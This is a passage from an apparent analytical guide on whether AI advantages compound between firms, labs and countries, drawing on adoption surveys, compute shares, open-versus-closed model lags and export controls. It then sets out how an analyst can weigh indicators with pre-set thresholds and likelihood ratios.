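The difference between the two countries' adoption rates doubled, the ratio fell, and the gap in log-odds hardly changed. A country's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't. On a standard S-shaped adoption curve, log-odds rise in a straight line over time, so a constant gap means that the follower is on the same curve with a constant delay. At the pace since 2023, that delay is about a year. The firm surveys therefore fit ordinary diffusion at least as well as they fit compounding.

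The worker surveys are better evidence of a widening gap. Between the two surveys, adoption rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy, so the gap grew on any of these scales. But the surveys were only eight months apart, and with 3,000 to 5,000 respondents per country, the difference between the American rise and the others is only about twice its sampling error.

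Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts France at 47.8%, well ahead of the United States, whereas Bick and colleagues found more use in the United States than in France, both at work and outside it. Microsoft counts everyone aged 15 to 64 and Bick and colleagues count only workers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Microsoft starts from activity recorded by its own products, and *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts this for device access and mobile phone use. If the adjustment is too large for France or too small for the United States, the ranking will be wrong, even if the data track changes within each country well.

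### Does adoption show up in national productivity?

Bick and colleagues also compared industries in 29 European countries. Industries where the share of firms using AI in 2025 was 10 percentage points higher had roughly 2 to 5 points more productivity growth over periods ending in 2024. American industries showed a similar pattern. The link did not appear from 2015 to 2019, which makes it less likely that the AI-using industries had always grown faster. But the link for 2019 to 2024 is not statistically significant without utilities, whose productivity is unusually volatile.

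Bick and colleagues don't call the link causal, and its size is a reason for caution. Suppose another 10% of an industry's firms adopt AI, all firms are the same size and only the adopters benefit. Each adopter would have to become 20% to 50% more productive to raise the industry's productivity by 2% to 5%. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that adopters gained 4%. Adopters are larger than other firms, which reduces the discrepancy but probably doesn't remove it. It seems more likely that some industries were growing quickly for other reasons and also took up AI.

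Workers' own estimates suggest a smaller effect. They imply that AI saves 2.3% of working hours in the United States and 1.4% in the six European countries, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. If firms turned all of that time into output, the United States would have gained about 0.9% on Europe.

### What Claude's users show about countries

Anthropic's Economic Index covers far more countries. It divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) gave Israel a score of 7, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Yet India had 5.8% of the world's Claude conversations in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic. A populous state can therefore rank near the top in total use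 even when its use per person is low.

In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) ran a test that closely matches the gap equation, comparing the logarithm of each American state's score with its value three months earlier. The estimated slope, which corresponds to the quarterly ρ, was 0.77, implying very fast catch-up. Some of this apparent catch-up may be Galton's fallacy. Countries showed no sign of converging or diverging.

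By February 2026, use per person was converging more slowly across American states, and the estimated time until it became roughly equal had risen from 2–5 years to 5–9. The gap between countries had widened slightly. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%.

The March edition also describes a way early adoption could reinforce itself. People who signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after accounting for the task, model and country. If practice causes this, countries that adopt early will get more from each hour of use. But people who found Claude unhelpful may have stopped using it, so the remaining long-term users may not be typical of everyone who started when they did.

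The newest edition, from June 2026, doesn't update use by country, but it reports a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users (Anthropic, 2026). When estimating how much of their work AI could do, respondents in high-income countries gave a share about 10 percentage points lower than respondents elsewhere. These users aren't representative of their countries, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI is less useful in poor countries because fewer people there use it.

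The index doesn't count use of rival products, and neither do OpenAI's customer records. Its country scores also leave out businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, so a country whose programmers moved from chatting with Claude to building it into their tools would appear to fall behind. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the index can't be used to compare adoption in the two leading AI states.

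### Who has the chips

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. CoreWeave and xAI, also American, bring the total to about 78%. The remaining 22% or so includes compute owned by smaller American firms, so China and all other countries together had less than that.

By Epoch AI's count, about 75% of the computing power in known large clusters was in the United States in May 2025, with 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. The count covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different.

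A company in one country can own chips located in another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, regardless of where the data centres are, and notes that Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. A Chinese lab could therefore train a model on chips that count as American. Epoch's estimate for China also excludes smuggled chips.

These shares imply a minimum lag in owned compute. If Chinese companies owned the full 22% and their stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, they would need about 14 months to reach America's end-of-2025 level. Others own some of that 22%, so the true lag is probably longer.

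### How far China's models are behind

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is also an estimate of China's lag behind the United States. Estimates for Kimi K3 range from just over one month to 11 months, depending on the method. In December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind.

All these lags are shorter than the 14-month lag in compute, so Chinese labs seem to have made up part of the shortfall by training more efficiently and learning from others. A country's total compute is also a poor guide to what one lab can do. If Chinese companies gave a few labs a larger share of their chips, those labs could stay close to American ones despite China's much smaller total stock.

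China leads in open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, which puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months ahead of Ergo. That three-month gap depends on when Anthropic released its models, because Ergo had reached the level of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi the level of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 84 days later. Ergo scored 323, Kimi 337 and the best closed model 368.

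The United States leads if the comparison includes every public model, and China leads if it includes only those that anyone can download. The second comparison matters most to countries that want to run AI on their own computers rather than depend on a foreign company's service.

### What export controls have tested

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. If access to computing power largely determines which labs stay close to the frontier, Chinese labs should have fallen further behind.

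China's lag hasn't grown under the export controls, at least on Raschka's index, where it was shorter at the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 than at the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. But the controls may still have slowed China, because without them its labs might have drawn level by now.

It is also unclear how much compute the controls took away. Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips to comply with them, Huawei made its own chips, and some buyers smuggled or rented chips they couldn't legally import. Suppose the controls would have halved a lab's compute, but smuggled and rented chips reduced the loss to 10%. If the lab's lag then stayed the same, this would show only that a 10% loss does little harm.

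A comparison with followers that could buy any chip they wanted would help. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, yet its best open model trails Moonshot's. This is evidence that access to chips isn't enough to keep a lab near the frontier, but the comparison covers only one pair of companies. Amazon also rents compute to Anthropic, so it may have less reason to put its best people and chips into its own model.

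The controls could hurt Chinese labs in ways that benchmarks don't measure. When Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3, it gave up revenue that could have paid for its next model. A lab short of chips can keep enough of them for training for a while by serving fewer customers, so its benchmark scores may hold up at first and weaken later. A better test would also track Chinese labs' revenue and how much customer demand they can meet.

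So far, the evidence suggests that restricting a rival's chips does not quickly make its models fall far behind. It can't show how close China would have been without the restrictions, or whether the restrictions will hold China back more as models need more compute.

### How trade spreads the gains

A country can gain from AI that other countries build and use. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, model this for the OECD using trade between industries in 76 economies. In their central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. Over the next decade, it adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person in OECD and G20 countries, depending on the country. After ten years, AI would have raised income per person in the country that gained most by about 9% relative to the country that gained least.

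In the model, trade helps countries that lag in adoption by making their imports cheaper. If American software firms use AI to cut their prices, a Chilean mine that buys the software benefits even if it doesn't use AI itself. Firms can also learn about AI from foreign suppliers that use it. But a country that competes with those American firms in selling software loses customers unless it adopts AI too. Filippucci and colleagues conclude that cheap imports can't replace strong adoption at home, especially in the industries that AI affects most.

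The model provides little evidence about compounding, because its scenarios largely set the pace of adoption in advance. It assumes that AI doesn't change the share of people in work. It also isn't designed to show whether a country that gains more would spend the extra income on data centres and research, and so gain even more.

Poor countries could miss most of the gains. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, consider three things that determine how much a country benefits, which in simple form multiply together:

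**productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can do × adoption**

Suppose AI makes people 30% more productive at any task it can do. In a rich country where it can do 20% of tasks and 40% of firms use it, productivity rises by 2.4%. In a poor country where it can do 10% of tasks and 5% of firms use it, the gain is 0.15%, one-sixteenth as large, even though the AI helps just as much with the tasks it can do.

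Chaar and colleagues found no clear evidence that the gain per task depends on a country's income, but the other two terms do differ. More people in poor countries work in farming, where AI can do less, and many lack electricity, internet access or basic schooling. ChatGPT use per person in low-income countries is about a tenth of that in high-income ones. For countries that lack what firms need to adopt AI, Chaar and colleagues cite projected gains of only 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next decade.

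Poor countries have younger workforces, and they have sometimes skipped a stage of technology, as when people bought mobile phones without ever owning a landline. Chaar and colleagues found no similar leap in advanced factory automation, which requires much more change within firms. AI could follow either path, depending on how it is used. A chatbot on a phone can spread the way phones did, but AI that runs a company's operations needs skilled staff and good records.

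### What earlier technologies suggest

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. If AI follows this trend, even poor countries will start using it soon after rich ones. Early figures are consistent with this. In 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic published data on Claude use in more than 150 countries.

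Catching up depends on how intensively a country uses a technology as well as when it adopts it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries' adoption lags shrank while the gap in how intensively countries used each technology grew. In their model, the two changes together account for 80% of the divergence between rich and poor countries' incomes since 1820. If AI follows this pattern, nearly every country will have it, but rich ones will use it far more.

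The American and European surveys show a larger gap in intensity than in adoption. The share of workers who use AI is at most 68% higher in the United States than in the European countries surveyed, but the share of working hours spent using AI is more than three times as high as in Germany, France and Italy. The top 20 countries' share of Claude use rose from 45% to 48%, which also suggests a gap in intensity. To fit Comin and Mestieri's pattern, the gap in hours would have to keep growing. Even that wouldn't prove compounding, because lasting differences in schooling or management could also cause it.

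In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues from history that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power by using new machine tools across many industries and training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

Testing Ding's argument would require comparing AI use outside the technology sector and economy-wide productivity growth in the United States and China. Neither Bick and colleagues' surveys nor Anthropic's index covers China, so they can't be used for that comparison. Ding's argument also depends on countries that didn't invent the technology being able to get it. If American labs kept their best models to themselves, inventing AI would matter more than inventing machine tools did, though other countries could still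 download a Chinese model.

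## Combining the indicators into a judgement

A competition authority or ministry may have to judge from incomplete evidence whether AI advantages have begun to compound. Its analyst should first choose one gap to assess, such as the one between leading and lagging manufacturers, because some advantages can compound while others don't. Before collecting data, the analyst should also define which competitors count as leaders and followers and write down which readings would count for and against compounding. The analyst then collects the data, weighs it and reports a probability.

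The table gives an indicator for each loop. The readings in the last column are about as likely whether or not advantages compound, so they should hardly change the analyst's mind.

| Loop | Indicator | Who publishes it, and how often | Under compounding | Under catch-up | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm productivity | Log gap between the same early leaders and followers | Researchers, occasionally; the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the overall spread, years late | Grows by more each year, even once AI is common and cheap | Peaks, then shrinks | The spread widens in the first few years |
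| Market share | Sales of the firms that led before adopting AI, relative to rivals' | Researchers, occasionally, from company accounts | The same firms gain faster as their lead grows | Followers or new firms win sales back | Concentration rises for a few years |
| User data | How much more data improves a product, and how many users that wins | Researchers and companies, in one-off experiments | Loop gain above 1 | A rival with far less data matches the leader's quality | The leader has the most users and data |
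| Compute | The leading lab's compute relative to its rivals', and who paid for it | Epoch AI: chip owners by quarter, labs' use by year | The ratio rises faster as the lead grows, and revenue pays for it | Smaller labs take a rising share of new chips | Every lab's compute grows quickly |
| Model capability | Followers' lag on the day they release a model | Epoch AI, every few months; Artificial Analysis, as models come out | Lengthens from one release to the next | Shortens | The lag rises between releases |
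| AI-assisted research | The leader's pace of progress minus its rivals' | METR, in one assessment of one lab so far | The difference widens as the lead grows | Rivals speed up just as much once they can buy the model | The leader speeds up |
| States | Gap in AI use, in log-odds, between the same countries | Anthropic and Microsoft publish use by country, every few months | Grows by more each year | Shrinks | The difference in percentage points grows |

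Several rows depend on occasional studies, so the analyst may have to commission one or ask companies for their records.

### Early signs and late ones

AI use and model lags are the earliest indicators. OpenAI can rank its business customers as soon as a month ends, and anyone can work out an open-weight model's lag within weeks of its release. Figures on compute take longer. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that labs were using in December 2025 were first published on September 9, 2026.

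Official productivity statistics take years to appear. The American series on productivity dispersion in retail relies on a census of businesses held every five years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Retail Sector Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP) Released*, published in 2025, announced the figures up to 2017. On that schedule, retail figures for 2027 would appear around 2035.

A gap could grow a lot while analysts wait for the later signs. If a log gap of 0.20 compounds with a yearly ρ of 1.1, it reaches 0.27 after three years and 0.43 after eight. But the early signs cover only the first links of a loop, and a gap in AI use may never become a gap in productivity. So it makes sense to use early signs to decide where to look more closely and later ones to check whether the rest of the loop works. If the gap in AI use widens sharply in 2026 and the same firms' lead in productivity hasn't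 grown by 2029, the link from use to productivity is probably weak.

When the official productivity figures arrive, the usual measure of spread may miss a few firms that are pulling ahead of the rest, because it compares the 75th percentile with the 25th. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* also gives the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles, which is more likely to show them.

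### Which signs discriminate best

The most direct sign of compounding is returns that rise with the earlier lead, which the term e represents in the growth equation for firms. The analyst has to measure the lead in an earlier period than the returns, or a lucky year will distort both.

The same firms staying on top is weaker evidence of compounding, since a well-managed firm could stay there for decades without any feedback. Turnover is more informative, because if new firms keep replacing the leaders, being ahead probably isn't helping firms get further ahead.

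A lag that lengthens at comparable release dates is informative because faster progress alone doesn't produce it. A longer lag means followers are taking more time to match the leaders. The cause could still be external, such as a new limit on the chips followers can buy.

The best way to tell a compounding lead from a persistent one is to see whether followers recover from an outside shock. Suppose a fire at a follower's data centre adds 0.10 to the log gap between it and the leader. After ten quarters, that extra 0.10 will have shrunk to about 0.03 if ρ is 0.9 a quarter, or grown to 0.26 if ρ is 1.1.

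### Thresholds set in advance

An analyst who checks enough indicators will almost always find one that looks like compounding. If ten independent indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 65%. Writing down the measure, period and threshold beforehand prevents the analyst from choosing the combination with the most striking result.

A small change in the threshold can reverse a result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores to detect faster AI progress, with a doubling of the pace as their threshold. In the real data, progress sped up 1.95-fold in spring 2024, just below the threshold. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing that number could have reported an acceleration by setting it at 1.9 or no acceleration by setting it at 2.

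The two thresholds below are this reference's own proposals, not established standards.

For model capability, the measure is the lag on the day a new best open-weight model comes out, on one fixed version of an index. The four release-day lags from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 90 days and typically varied by about 30 days. An average above 135 days over the next three counts as a sign of compounding, one below 45 days as a sign of catch-up, and anything in between as no clear change. If the lags keep varying as they have, the average would exceed 135 days by chance about 7% of the time.

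If a year passes without a new best open-weight model, the lag at the end of that year should count as one of the three. Otherwise followers could fall so far behind that they release nothing worth measuring, and the average wouldn't reflect it.

For firms' use of AI, a supplier such as OpenAI would rank its customers by tokens per active user in one month and start measuring the next month, so that chance highs and lows in the ranking month don't distort the results. It would then follow the same top and middle tenths for a year, tracking the gap between them in log tokens per active user. If the gap grows by at least 10% in each half of the year, that counts as a sign of compounding. For example, it might rise from 1.00 to 1.10 and then to 1.21, with the second rise larger than the first. If the gap is at least 10% smaller after a year, that counts as a sign of catch-up. The supplier should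 also report how many firms in each group stopped being customers, because departures can also shrink the gap.

### Weighing the evidence

The signs will rarely all agree, so the analyst needs a way to combine them. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly one reading favours compounding:

**likelihood ratio = chance of the reading if the lead compounds ÷ chance of the reading if it doesn't**

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

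The chance of seeing a result without compounding has to account for both persistent leads and catch-up. Suppose the same firms would stay on top 90% of the time if their lead compounds, 80% if an outside cause sustains it and 20% if followers are catching up. If the last two cases are equally likely, the chance without compounding is 50%. Seeing the same firms on top then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 in favour of compounding. Seeing them replaced has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which is much stronger evidence against compounding than their staying on top is for it.

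A ratio of 1 means the reading doesn't help us judge. An early rise in productivity dispersion has a ratio close to 1 because it fits both a compounding lead and the experimentation and shakeout that Cunningham, Foster and colleagues examine in *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*.

In this example with invented numbers, the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3, meaning that compounding is a third as likely as no compounding.

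| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of compounding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signs | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| The gap in AI use grows between the same firms | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The leaders' spending on AI grows faster than the followers' | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Followers recover after an outage | 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if each sign adds new information. Suppose the first two signs come from the same supplier's records, and the supplier charges by the token. Spending then follows from use, so the analyst should drop the second sign. The odds become 1/3 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, or a probability of about 33%. If spending contains a little extra information, perhaps because some leaders pay for more expensive models, a ratio of 1.2 in place of 1.5 would give about 38%.

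The final probability depends as much on the starting odds as on the indicators. The three ratios in the table multiply to 2.25, which would raise a starting probability from 10% to 20%, or from 50% to 69%. Publishing the combined ratio along with the final probability lets readers who disagree about the starting odds apply their own.

Most likelihood ratios will be rough judgements, but simulations can supply some of them. Ho and colleagues created artificial benchmark scores, so they knew whether progress had accelerated in each simulation. Under moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months if all models accelerated. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, the likelihood ratio for an alarm would be only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 25% probability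 of acceleration to about 47%.

The false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data, so the maximum likelihood ratio for an alarm ranges from about 7 down to less than 2. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. An alarm would concern the pace of AI progress as a whole, so it would provide little evidence about the gap between labs unless the analyst applied the method to leaders and followers separately.

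### How the exercise goes wrong

Indicators that share a source can agree because they share its errors. Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips and who uses them, and both estimates rely partly on company disclosures and outside analysts. If an analyst firm overestimates one company's purchases, both estimates may be too high. By contrast, *How far behind are open models* finds essentially the same trend in public and private benchmarks, which have no tests in common. That agreement is stronger evidence, although both sets of benchmarks test many of the same models.

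Shared errors can also make a comparison more reliable than it looks. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with a range of 155.4 to 165.8, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The ranges overlap, but if the same error raises or lowers both scores together, the gap hardly changes. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its chip estimates, where uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales affects every company that buys from it. The analyst should therefore ask for the uncertainty in the gap itself.

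Companies choose which of their results to put first. Fortune (2026) found that a table on page 35 of an OpenAI study showed no significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees used AI. The revenue figures dated from before the employees began using ChatGPT, so they couldn't show whether AI had raised revenue. An analyst who receives an AI company's figures on its customers' AI use should ask for those customers' revenue after they began using it, and treat a refusal as missing evidence rather than as proof of failure.

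Changing an index's contents can make a gap appear to widen or narrow. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis removed three widely used benchmarks from its Intelligence Index in January 2026. In June, it upgraded three tests and removed another (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it added two tests, dropped one that had become too easy and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0 was out by the start of November.

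Suppose an open-weight model trails by 4 points on public tests and by 10 on private ones. Raising the weight of private tests from 20% to 40% of the index widens the measured gap from 5.2 to 6.4 points, even though no model has changed.

Scoring every model on one version avoids this, and yaroslavvb did so with version 4.1. But tests hard enough for today's best models are too hard for models from 2023, so the ranking among those older models is mostly noise. Older models may also have no score on a new version. Raschka lists such models as "N/A" for version 5.0, even if they had a score on the previous version.

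Firms can also game a measure once it becomes a target. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb a company leaderboard of token use. Amazon and Meta soon scrapped such tracking, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). OpenAI now lets business customers compare their AI use with other companies', which could tempt managers to set similar targets. If leading firms respond more eagerly than the rest, the gap in token use will grow even if the gap in useful work does not.

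Labs can do the same with benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared models' scores on benchmarks that labs advertise with those on benchmarks they don't. Models looked better on the advertised benchmarks by less than three months' worth of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance. An analyst can repeat this check with each new set of scores.

Thresholds that the analyst publishes in advance can become targets too. The analyst can instead give them to an outside auditor, who keeps them sealed until the data arrive.
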